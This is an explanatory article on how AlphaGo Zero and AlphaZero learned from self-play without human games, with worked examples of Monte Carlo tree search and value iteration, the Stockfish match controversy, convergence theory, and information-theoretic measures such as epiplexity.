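# Self-play from known rules: how game-playing systems exceeded human data, and whether language models can

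## What did AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero achieve without human games?

DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory in London, announced the game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in late 2017. Each began with random moves, learned by playing millions of games against itself without using any human games, and became stronger than any human player. They are now the usual example in arguments about whether a machine can go beyond what people have recorded.

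AlphaGo Zero plays only Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, capturing enemy stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaZero plays Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess with a larger board, in which a captured piece changes sides and can return to play. The rules of each game fit on a few pages, but no computer can work through every position in Go. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of possible positions at roughly 10^170, with about 300 moves to choose from at each turn.

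Both programs use a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of numbers that training gradually adjusts to improve its outputs. The network takes a board position and produces a policy, which gives each available move a probability, and a value, a single number that estimates how the game will end. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations, using the policy to guide which ones it explores and the value to judge the positions they lead to. DeepMind used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of positions through repeated simulations and favours moves that look promising or have been little explored.

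The training data come from self-play, in which the program plays both sides of a game and the rules determine the winner. The result serves as the reward, and the network learns to predict both the winner and the moves that the search ranked highest.

Researchers measure playing strength on the Elo scale, where only differences between ratings matter. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a draw worth half a win. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of about 75%.

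### The worry about copying experts

DeepMind's earlier Go programs first learned to predict human players' moves and then improved through self-play. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. The computer scientist Satinder Singh said in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017) that with imitation, "the best you can do is learn to imitate humans". In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper that introduced AlphaGo Zero, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues likewise warned that expert data may limit how well systems trained on it can perform.

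AlphaGo Lee, which trained first on human games and then through self-play, had already beaten one of the best players alive. Learning from human games clearly did not limit a system to human-level play if self-play followed, but nobody knew whether the human games were necessary.

"Exceeding human data" here means playing better than anyone whose games are in the data, which a match can test. This is different from having information that the data lacks. A program trained on the games of thousands of amateurs, who all blunder occasionally but in different positions, might beat every one of them by choosing the move most of them prefer, without any idea that is absent from their games. A program could also have information that no record contains, such as judgements of positions nobody has ever reached, and still play badly.

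### Two training runs

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games of self-play. It used 1,600 search simulations to choose each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. After 36 hours it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee. After 72 hours DeepMind played the two against each other under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, with two hours for each side, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. It ran on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

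AlphaGo Zero also had a better network, so that score doesn't isolate the effect of training without human data. When Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on the same set of games, the newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more.

The second run used a network twice as deep, trained from scratch for 40 days over 29 million games. It was tested against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. AlphaGo Master was a much better comparison than the first run's opponent because it used the same network design, learning algorithm and form of search as AlphaGo Zero. However, it began from human games and kept some handcrafted inputs, along with rollouts, which are quick simulated games played to the end to judge a position. AlphaGo Zero won 89–11. In a separate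 tournament at five seconds a move, it had rated 5,185 against AlphaGo Master's 4,858, a gap that predicts a score of about 87%, close to the match result. Starting from human games had given AlphaGo Master no lasting advantage, though the match cannot separate the effect of the human games from that of the handcrafted inputs and rollouts.

The evidence that AlphaGo Zero plays better than people is indirect, because its published matches were all against programs. It beat AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its games against professionals. Canaan and colleagues argue that no comparison between a human and a machine can be entirely fair, because the two differ in experience, computing power and much else. AlphaGo Zero needed far more practice than people do. It played 4.9 million games in training, and someone who played ten a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many.

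### The same network, trained on human games

Silver and colleagues ran the cleanest test of the ceiling alongside the first run. They trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's for three days on human games from KGS, an online Go server, to predict the human players' moves. It predicted them more accurately than any previously published system, getting 60.4% right on KGS games it had not seen.

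In a collection of professional games, the human-trained network predicted the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's self-taught network. The human-trained network also played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training and finished far stronger.

The network trained to imitate human games predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it was the weaker player. Imitation trains a network to match the human's move whether the move was good or bad, while AlphaGo Zero was trained to favour moves that a search had found to be strong. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy different in kind from human play.

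The paper is inconsistent about which network better predicted the winners of professional games. The main text says the human-trained network did, but the appendix reports a lower mean squared error for the self-taught network (0.177, against 0.207). If the appendix is right, the human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves but worse at predicting who would win, which is consistent with its weaker play.

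The experiment has limits. The imitator learned from KGS games, which were played by amateurs (mostly strong ones), and an imitator of professionals alone might have done better. The amount of data also differed. Quanta Magazine reports that the earlier AlphaGo versions learned from 100,000 human games, a small fraction of what self-play produced in three days. The imitator also never went on to self-play, so the experiment tests only imitation by itself. The match with AlphaGo Master better shows what human games add when self-play follows.

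### AlphaZero and the argument over Stockfish

AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess, shogi and Go. DeepMind trained a separate network for each, using 5,000 TPUs to generate the self-play games. The results in the table come from *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018).

| Game | Opponent | Training time | AlphaZero's result |
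|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | 9 hours | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | 12 hours | won 91.2% of games |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | 13 days | won 61% of games |

In Go, AlphaZero played the smaller AlphaGo Zero, not the version that had trained for 40 days. In chess, computers had already surpassed people, since IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion in 1997. The match against Stockfish was interesting because it tested self-play against decades of human chess knowledge written into code. Stockfish judged positions by features such as pawn structure and king safety, which strong players and programmers had written by hand and carefully weighted. It searched about 60 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 60,000.

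The first report of this result drew heavy criticism. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported that AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match against Stockfish. Each side had one minute per move, and Stockfish ran on 64 threads with one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed. Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, printed the full reply of Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers. Romstad wrote that the fixed time per move made Stockfish's time management useless, although its programmers had put much effort into it. He added that the version was a year old, ran on more threads than anyone had properly tested, and had far too little memory for that many threads. He expected many more draws under normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained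 that AlphaZero had a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like a laptop. AlphaZero used thousands of chips for training but played the match on a single machine with four TPUs, so his complaint was only half right.

The *Science* paper answered most of this criticism. In its main match of 1,000 games, each side had three hours plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it had in the computer championship. AlphaZero won by 574.5 to 425.5. Romstad was right about the draws, whose share rose from 72% to 84%, and AlphaZero's implied lead shrank from about 100 Elo points to about 50. AlphaZero also beat a newer Stockfish and one with a strong opening book, and it won with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time. Stockfish came out ahead only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth of its time, as McGourty (2018) pointed out in *AlphaZero really is that good*.

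The two programs' hardware is hard to compare fairly. Stockfish could not use TPUs and AlphaZero was built for them, so each ran on the kind of machine that suited it. Romstad's complaint about training time is valid, because AlphaZero first overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on 5,000 chips, which is equivalent to more than two years on one chip.

### What the designers supplied

Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge of Go that went into AlphaGo Zero, and described separately how they had set up its search. Together these come to five things:

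- Perfect rules. The program always had the list of legal moves, could work out the position after any sequence of moves, and could tell when a game was over (after two passes, or at 722 moves).
- A scoring method. Self-play used Tromp-Taylor scoring, a version of the rules that gives a definite result even if a game stops before the borders of the territories are settled. The ordinary human scoring rules do not.
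- An input shaped like the board. The network received the stones as a 19 by 19 image, together with the preceding seven positions and the colour to move.
- The symmetries of Go. Turning or mirroring the board changes nothing in the game, so each position could serve as eight training examples. The search also turned and mirrored positions at random before the network judged them.
- Tuned search settings. An automatic procedure chose the settings of MCTS with the help of a network from a preliminary run, and did so again for the 40-day run with the network from the three-day run.

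AlphaGo Zero had no opening book and no rules of thumb. Earlier Go programs all had a rule against filling in their own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. AlphaGo Zero had to learn on its own that filling them is usually a bad idea.

AlphaZero did not use Go's symmetries, which chess and shogi lack, and still slightly outplayed the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, so the symmetries were helpful but not essential. It also reused AlphaGo Zero's search settings in all three games, except for the amount of random noise that makes it try unusual moves, which its designers scaled to the typical number of legal moves. However, the chess and shogi networks needed more of the rules in their inputs, such as whether castling is still legal and how often a position has occurred.

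The title of the AlphaGo Zero paper includes the phrase "without human knowledge", and DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), went further, describing the method as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The psychologist Gary Marcus thought such language overstated the case. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) pointed out that programmers had built in tree search, as they had in virtually every Go program of the previous decade, rather than having the program learn it from experience. They also chose convolutional layers, which apply the same pattern detector across the board and so suit a game in which a local shape means much the same wherever it appears. Deciding to use symmetries in Go but not in chess also took people who knew both games, and one of the AlphaGo Zero paper's authors was Fan Hui, the former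 European champion.

Marcus compared AlphaGo Zero with an earlier DeepMind system for Atari video games, which received only the screen, the score and the joystick moves, with no rules and no tree search. He assumed, reasonably but without an experiment to show it, that the Atari system could not have mastered Go. If that is right, AlphaGo Zero's extra structure must explain part of its strength.

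The AlphaGo Zero paper is titled "Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge", but most of its text makes a narrower claim. Silver and colleagues claim superhuman play "given no knowledge of the domain beyond basic rules", and they count as domain knowledge whatever someone would have to replace before the program could learn a different game of the same type. Tree search and convolution would carry over, so they don't count. Marcus counts them as knowledge because people devised them and put them in. He is plainly right about the title. AlphaZero's results support DeepMind's narrower claim, since a search and a network design made for Go also worked in chess and shogi, whose rules suit convolution less well.

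Marcus conceded that the same machinery may well be enough for any two-player zero-sum game without chance or hidden information, but doubted that it would be enough much beyond that. Only the method carried over between games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, notes that an AlphaZero network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

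## How does self-play turn the rules of a game into skill?

The method that carried over from Go to chess and shogi trains a network on games it plays against itself, uses the updated network to play the next games, and repeats.

### The search before each move

The program builds a tree of positions, starting from the current one. For every legal move in the tree, it stores three numbers. P is the prior, the probability that the network's policy assigns to the move. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the move. Q is the average value of the positions those simulations reached, for the player choosing the move, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

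Each simulation walks down the tree from the current position. At every step it takes the move with the highest score

Q + c · P · √ΣN / (1 + N)

where ΣN is the total number of visits to the moves available at that point, and the constant c sets how much weight exploration gets. Q favours moves that have turned out well so far. The other term favours moves with a high prior and few visits. It falls as the move itself collects visits and rises slowly while its rivals collect them, so even a neglected move eventually gets another look.

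The walk stops at a position that the tree doesn't yet contain. The network evaluates that position once, giving priors for the moves from it and a value v. The program adds the position to the tree and updates N and Q for every move on the path. If a simulation reaches the end of a game, the exact result under the rules replaces the network's estimate. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move of self-play, half of AlphaGo Zero's 1,600.

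Instead of averaging, traditional chess engines use minimax, which values a position by assuming both sides play their best line. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network better because the network's estimates contain stray errors. These errors tend to cancel when averaged over a large part of the tree, whereas minimax carries the biggest one up to the move under consideration.

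After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts into a probability distribution, π. Each move's probability is proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the move's visit count and the temperature τ controls how random the play is. AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of a self-play game, so it chose moves in proportion to their visit counts, which kept the games from all following the same opening. After that it set τ close to zero, which amounts to playing the most visited move.

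### Ten simulations by hand

In this example, a position has three legal moves. The network gives move A a prior of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that every simulation through a given move returns the same evaluation: −0.2 for A, +0.4 for B and 0 for C. We set c = 1 and start Q at 0 for unvisited moves. The table shows each move's score before each simulation.

| Simulation | A | B | C | Move taken |
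|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | B |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.14 | B |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.17 | B |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.20 | B |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.22 | B |
| 7 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.24 | A |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.26 | B |
| 9 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.28 | B |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.30 | B |

Before the first simulation ΣN is zero, so all three scores are zero and the tie goes to A, which has the highest prior. A returns −0.2. Its score is now −0.2 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.10, while B's is 0 + 0.3 × 1/1 = 0.30, so the second simulation visits B, which returns +0.4. B's score stays highest until the seventh simulation, when A's exploration term has grown just enough for A to be visited again. The final visit counts are 2, 8 and 0, so with τ = 1 the training target π is 0.2, 0.8 and 0.

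The network's policy had favoured A, but its evaluations of the positions one move later favoured B, and the search used those evaluations to correct the policy. Drawing moves from the priors gives an average evaluation of 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0 = 0, while drawing them from π gives 0.28. The correction used no outside information about good play. The rules determined the position after each move, and the network evaluated it. In a real search the evaluations also change as the tree deepens, so the correction can draw on positions many moves ahead and sometimes on finished games.

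C is a better move than A here (0 against −0.2), but A has two visits and C has none because C's prior was so low. With these numbers, the search would first try C on simulation 24. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) explains this behaviour in general terms. AlphaZero's visit shares approximate the best compromise between choosing high-value moves and staying close to the network's own policy.

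The number of simulations matters too. If the search had stopped after one, the target would have been 1, 0, 0, with all the weight on the worst move. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) points out that AlphaZero doesn't guarantee an improvement when simulations are few. A later variant, Gumbel AlphaZero, provides that guarantee by sampling a set of candidate moves and eliminating the weaker ones in rounds.

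### From finished games to a better network

When a game ends, the rules determine its result, z. Each position from the game gets z = +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. AlphaZero added 0 for draws.

To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigned games that its own estimates showed as clearly lost, so the results of those games came partly from the network. As a check, it played 10% of games to the end regardless, and it set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations gave up a game it could have won.

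The program stores each position with its π and z. Training draws batches of 2,048 positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's value for the position and p is its list of move probabilities. The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second is the cross-entropy, the negative sum of each move's share in π times the logarithm of its probability in p, which is smallest when p equals π. The last is the sum of the squared parameters times a small constant c, which reduces fitting to noise in the data. This c was 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero and is unrelated to the c in the selection rule.

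In the worked example, the policy term starts at −(0.2 ln 0.6 + 0.8 ln 0.3), or about 1.07, and would fall to 0.50 if the network learned the target exactly. If the network had predicted v = 0 and the player to move went on to win, the value term would be 1. Training therefore raises B's prior, lowers the other two and raises the value. The next search from a similar position starts with more weight on B and can use its simulations to explore what happens after B.

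### Policy iteration and Expert Iteration

Silver and colleagues describe the loop as a form of policy iteration, a classic algorithm that alternates between two steps. Policy evaluation estimates the value of each position, which is the expected result if play follows the current policy. Policy improvement then changes the policy to prefer moves that lead to positions with better values. For a tiny game, a table could hold the policy and value for every position.

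In AlphaGo Zero, search improves the policy, since the search probabilities π usually pick much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities p. Self-play games then evaluate the improved policy, because each game's outcome z is a sample of what happens when that policy plays both sides. Training fits the network to both π and z. The network can't reproduce every π and z exactly, but unlike a table, it also outputs move probabilities and a value estimate for positions that no game has reached.

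Anthony, Tian and Barber, at University College London, independently arrived at the same design, which they called Expert Iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). Their first version came out after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before that paper was published. The "expert" is a slow tree search, and the "apprentice" is a fast neural network that learns to imitate it. Ordinary imitation stops helping once the apprentice matches the expert, but in Expert Iteration the apprentice then guides the search, which makes the expert stronger. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classifies this as approximate policy iteration in which each improvement looks several moves ahead instead of one.

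Anthony and colleagues tested the steps separately in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, using a 9×9 board. A network trained to imitate plain MCTS with 10,000 simulations per move played about as well as that search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. Search guided by such a network beat plain MCTS in 97% of games, whereas doubling the number of simulations in plain MCTS gave a win rate of only 56%. Later in training, apprentices comfortably outplayed the experts of earlier rounds.

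They also found out why it helps to train on all the visit counts. They trained one network to predict only the move that the search chose, and another to predict the full distribution of visits. The two predicted the search's choice about equally well (error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%), but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are almost equally good, their visit counts are similar, so training penalizes the network little for confusing them. The network can then be more accurate where a mistake matters more.

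Their final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion Hex program, when both used 10,000 search iterations. They estimate that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training.

### Why errors shrink from the end of the game backwards

A loop in which a network learns from its own search could simply reinforce its mistakes. The final positions prevent this, because the rules score them exactly. The effect is easiest to see in value iteration, a related method that updates a table of values directly. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, write the update in a form that, without its discount factor, reads

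new V(s) = the maximum over moves a of [R(s, a) − old V(s′)]

V(s) is the value of position s for the player to move, and s′ is the position after move a. R is the result if the move ends the game and 0 otherwise. The minus sign is there because a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the player who moved.

In one example game, two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Every pile size starts with a value of 0, and each sweep updates all the values together.

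| Stones left | Sweep 1 | Sweep 2 | Sweep 3 | Sweep 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The first sweep gives the correct values for piles of one and two, since the player to move can win at once. The second marks a pile of three as a loss, because either move leaves the opponent a winning pile. The third marks piles of four and five as wins, because the player can leave three. Correct values spread back from the end of the game, whatever the starting values. In a game that lasts at most h moves, value iteration gives the exact value of every position after at most h sweeps.

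AlphaGo Zero gives the result z to every position of a game at once instead of sweeping backwards like this, but the result is a more reliable guide to late positions than to early ones. Near the end, players have few moves left in which to lose a winning position, so even bad players usually produce the right result. The result from an opening position depends on hundreds of later moves, which are random early in training. The network can therefore learn late positions first. More accurate values for late positions improve the moves that lead up to them, which makes the results from earlier positions more reliable.

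The play of small AlphaZero-style programs fits this account. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared one with a perfect solver in Chomp, a game in which each player in turn picks a square on a grid and removes it along with everything below and to its right. Whoever has to take the top left square loses. On a 10 by 11 board, the program began all 60 test games with a mistake, and its play became consistently correct only after much of the board was gone. Late positions are also easier because there are fewer moves to choose from, so the pattern doesn't prove the explanation.

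Kong and colleagues also measured how often a game's result is misleading about a position. In Connect Four, where players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four, they found 814 self-play positions that the player to move should have lost against perfect play. In 117 of them (14%), that player won anyway because the opponent later made a mistake. When this happens in training, the network learns the wrong value for the position.

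### Root noise and the 55% gate

In the worked example, C got no visits, so its training target is zero. Training lowers its prior further, which makes the next search even less likely to try it. If C were the best move, the program might never learn to play it.

AlphaGo Zero guarded against this by adding random noise to the priors of the moves at the root of the tree, which is the current position. Each new prior was 0.75 times the network's prior plus 0.25 times the move's share of a random distribution that tends to favour a few moves. If the noise in the example fell entirely on C, its prior would rise from 0.1 to 0.325 and the second simulation would try it. C's evaluation of 0 would then send the search back to B. The noise can therefore get a move tried, but the search can still reject it. Anthony and colleagues added no noise because the exploration term in their selection rule already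 ensured that every move at the root was tried at least once.

AlphaGo Zero also tested new networks before using them for self-play. Every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them, which corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points. An equally strong network would pass by luck about one time in fifty. The test also kept networks that had got worse from adding weaker games to the training data.

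AlphaZero dropped the gate and always generated games with the latest network. Silver and colleagues report that it reached similar strength in all independent training runs. Anthony and colleagues also found such tests unnecessary, so the gate looks more like a precaution than an essential part of the method.

### What is guaranteed, and what isn't

Value iteration is guaranteed to reach perfect play when it has a table of all positions. But *Learning to Play* puts the number of positions at about 10^47 for chess and 10^71 for shogi, and Go has far more. A neural network has to replace the table, so the guarantee no longer holds. Changing the network to fit one position also changes its output for others, and the search relies on that output.

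Shah, Somani and colleagues (2020), in *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games*, worked out conditions under which a loop like AlphaGo Zero's does converge to optimal play:

- The search must, on average, reduce the error of the estimates by a set factor.
- Training must carry this accuracy over to positions outside the data, increasing the error by no more than a constant factor.
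- Exploration must reach a representative set of positions in a finite expected time.

If the search can remove more error than training adds, the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. Shah and colleagues proved that all three conditions hold for a version that explores at random and estimates each position from its nearest neighbours in the data. They did not prove this for neural networks, and wrote that existing techniques seem unable to fully explain how well these networks generalise.

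Their version is also extremely slow. For a game whose positions vary along d dimensions, reaching an error of ε takes roughly ε^−(d+4) steps. With ten dimensions, halving the error takes about 16,000 times as many steps. No method can do much better in the worst case, since Shah and colleagues also proved a lower bound of roughly ε^−(d+2). A Go board has 361 points, so this kind of worst-case guarantee can't explain how AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. Go must have regularities that the network can learn, but the theory doesn't identify which games have them.

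Search also affects whether policy iteration converges. AlphaZero estimates values from the games it plays, and whether policy iteration converges with such estimates was an open problem. *On The Convergence Of Policy Iteration-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that it does if the search looks far enough ahead. In games where both players move at the same time, simple forms of policy iteration can fail to converge, and *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) also uses lookahead to make them converge.

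According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), search improves the policy only if the values it uses are accurate enough. Those values are slow to learn, because a game of 200 moves gives 200 search distributions but only one independent result.

Self-play training has been more stable in practice than theory guarantees. Silver and colleagues saw AlphaGo Zero improve smoothly, without the oscillations and forgetting that earlier work had led them to expect. Boige and colleagues trained networks by value iteration in Connect Four and Hex, combining three ingredients known to make learning diverge (the "deadly triad"): a network in place of a table, training on the network's own estimates, and learning from moves that the current policy wouldn't choose. None of their 20 runs in each game diverged. They suggest that errors may partly cancel because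 the value changes sign with each turn, so an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate for the other, but they haven't tested this.

Self-play can train stably and still fall short of perfect play. In Connect Four, Kong and colleagues' program matched the solver on 78.5% of moves and made at least one mistake in each of its 60 games. This is a strict test, because the solver also ranks faster wins higher, while AlphaZero gets the same reward for a slow win as for a quick one. Chomp doesn't have this complication, yet the program matched the solver on only 47% of gradable moves on the 10 by 11 board. When Kong and colleagues added the solver's best moves to the training targets, keeping the same network design and amount of search, the program played all 60 games on that board perfectly. The network was therefore capable of perfect play from the start of the game, although self-play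 alone hadn't produced it.

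## Do the rules already contain everything the system learns?

The rules of chess can be written as a program of a few hundred bytes, and the procedure that trained AlphaZero on them was also short. Training used no human games and produced a network with tens of millions of parameters. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a puzzle, because the two standard measures of information both imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

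### Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If a variable X takes each value x with probability P(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = the sum over all x of P(x) · log₂(1/P(x))

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a thousand independent flips have 1,000 bits. An outcome with only one possibility has an entropy of zero. The result of chess under perfect play is an example, because the rules allow only one answer, even though nobody knows what it is.

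A deterministic function can't raise entropy, because it gives a single output for each input. The data processing inequality sets a similar limit on mutual information, I(X; W), which is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about W. If Y is computed from X alone, then I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W). For example, sharpening a blurred photograph of a number plate may make the plate easier to read, but it can't add information about the plate. By the same reasoning, games that a program generates from the rules would seem to add nothing to the rules.

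Kolmogorov complexity does without probabilities. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A million zeros have a very short program. A million coin flips almost certainly don't, since there are far fewer short programs than sequences of flips. Computing something from x adds at most the length of the program that does the computing, plus a constant:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

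For AlphaZero, x is the rules and f is the training procedure, including any numbers used to seed its random choices. A program containing both can run the training and print the finished network, so the network's complexity is at most the length of that program, however many parameters the network has. *A General Theory of Information and Computation* (Adriaans, 2016) takes the principle "Deterministic computing does not create information" as one of the foundations of the subject.

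### Perfect play as a short program

Perfect play has an even shorter description than AlphaZero's network. The minimax program needs little more than the formula behind value iteration: a finished position is worth its result, and any other position s is worth the largest of −V(s′) over the positions s′ that one move can reach. Together with the rules, this formula completely describes perfect chess. A harder game would not need a longer formula, only more running time, which grows exponentially with the size of the board. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the best strategy contains little information for anyone with unlimited computation.

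Nim is small enough to compare this brute-force program with a learned pattern. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

Brute force works backwards from the empty board, as value iteration did for the single pile of stones. The table shows the result for the player to move when one heap has one counter and the other two have up to three each.

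| | 0 in third heap | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in second heap | win | loss | win | win |
| 1 | loss | win | win | win |
| 2 | win | win | win | loss |
| 3 | win | win | loss | win |

In 1901, Charles Bouton published the pattern behind such tables. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one under the other, the player to move loses exactly when every column has an even number of ones. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the position is lost. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101, and only the middle column has an odd number of ones. The player to move can win by taking two counters from the heap of three, which makes that column even too.

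In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) studied Nim with up to seven heaps, which start with 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 counters. The seven-heap game has 645,120 positions, so recording the winner of each one separately takes 645,120 bits. Bouton's rule implies that only 41,472 of the positions are lost, and a code that exploits this imbalance would need about 222,000 bits. A program that applies Bouton's rule takes a few hundred bits and determines the winner of every position.

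The brute-force program is about as short. Bouton's pattern only saves time, so someone with unlimited time would not need it. Checking a position with the pattern takes one pass over the heaps, while the number of positions that brute force may have to examine grows to 3.7 billion with ten heaps.

A rule that is short and quick to compute can still be hard to learn. Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim, and with seven heaps its policy picked the right move hardly more often than a random one did. Part of a Go board usually gives some indication of who is ahead, but hiding a single Nim heap can leave the winner completely undetermined, so the network isn't rewarded for learning a rule that is almost right.

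Zhou and Riis report that the value network reached 90% accuracy with five heaps. This is weaker evidence of learning than it looks, because by Bouton's rule exactly 90% of five-heap positions are wins for the player to move. A network that always predicted a win would score the same if every position counted equally. The comparison of moves is more informative, and in it the program clearly beat random choice with five heaps.

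The failure also depends on the network's input. According to *NIM*, a demonstration page from Queen Mary University of London, a network given the previous position as well as the current one can learn to undo the effect of the opponent's last move. If every column was even before that move, the change in the one heap is enough to show which columns are now odd.

### Information for an observer with limited time

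Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity both ignore how long a computation takes. Finzi and colleagues propose two measures that take it into account. They consider programs that give every possible dataset a probability and must finish within T steps. Among these, they choose the program P that makes the following total as small as possible:

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help, which is small when the program predicts the data well. For the best program, the first term is the data's *epiplexity*, the structure that an observer with time T can find, and the second is the data's *time-bounded entropy*, which is whatever still looks random to that observer.

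A long run of coin flips has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, since no program predicts it better than a very simple one that gives every sequence the same probability. The sequence 010101… has very little of either.

A pseudorandom generator, which cryptography uses to stretch a short secret key into a long stream of bits, shows how the new measures differ from the old. If it turns a random 256-bit key into a million bits, the Shannon entropy of the output is still at most 256 bits. But to an observer who doesn't have the key and can't try all the possible ones, the output looks like a million coin flips. Finzi and colleagues prove that if the generator is secure, the output's time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. A deterministic computation has therefore created information for this observer, though only in the form of noise.

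It is harder to prove that structure can be created. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Finzi and colleagues show that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. But the base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20, far less than a trained network seems to hold, and the proof doesn't give an example of such data. The evidence that structure can be created therefore comes mainly from experiments.

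### Cellular automata 15, 30 and 54

The main experiment uses elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells with the state 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new state depends on its own state and its two neighbours' states. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, and a rule assigns a new state of 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules.

Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict from a starting row of 64 cells what the row would be 48 steps later. The starting row determines the answer, so by Shannon's measure no uncertainty remains once that row is known. The programs that generated the data also differed by little more than the eight bits of the rule.

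| Rule | New state of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | 1 if exactly one of these holds: the left neighbour is 1; the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Highest possible | Almost none |
| 54 | 1 if exactly one of these holds: the cell is 1; at least one neighbour is 1 | Medium | High |

Over 48 steps, rule 15 only shifts the row by 48 cells, and the networks learned this quickly. They made no progress under rule 30, but their predictions under rule 54 kept improving with more computation. Rule 54 produces patterns that move along the row and change when they collide, and a network that recognises these patterns can predict part of the outcome without working through every step.

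Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity using only neural networks, because nobody can search through all programs. Their simplest estimate comes from the training curve. It adds up, over all the training data, how much worse each prediction made during training was than the finished network's prediction. The total is small if the network learns at once or never, and large if it keeps improving for a long time.

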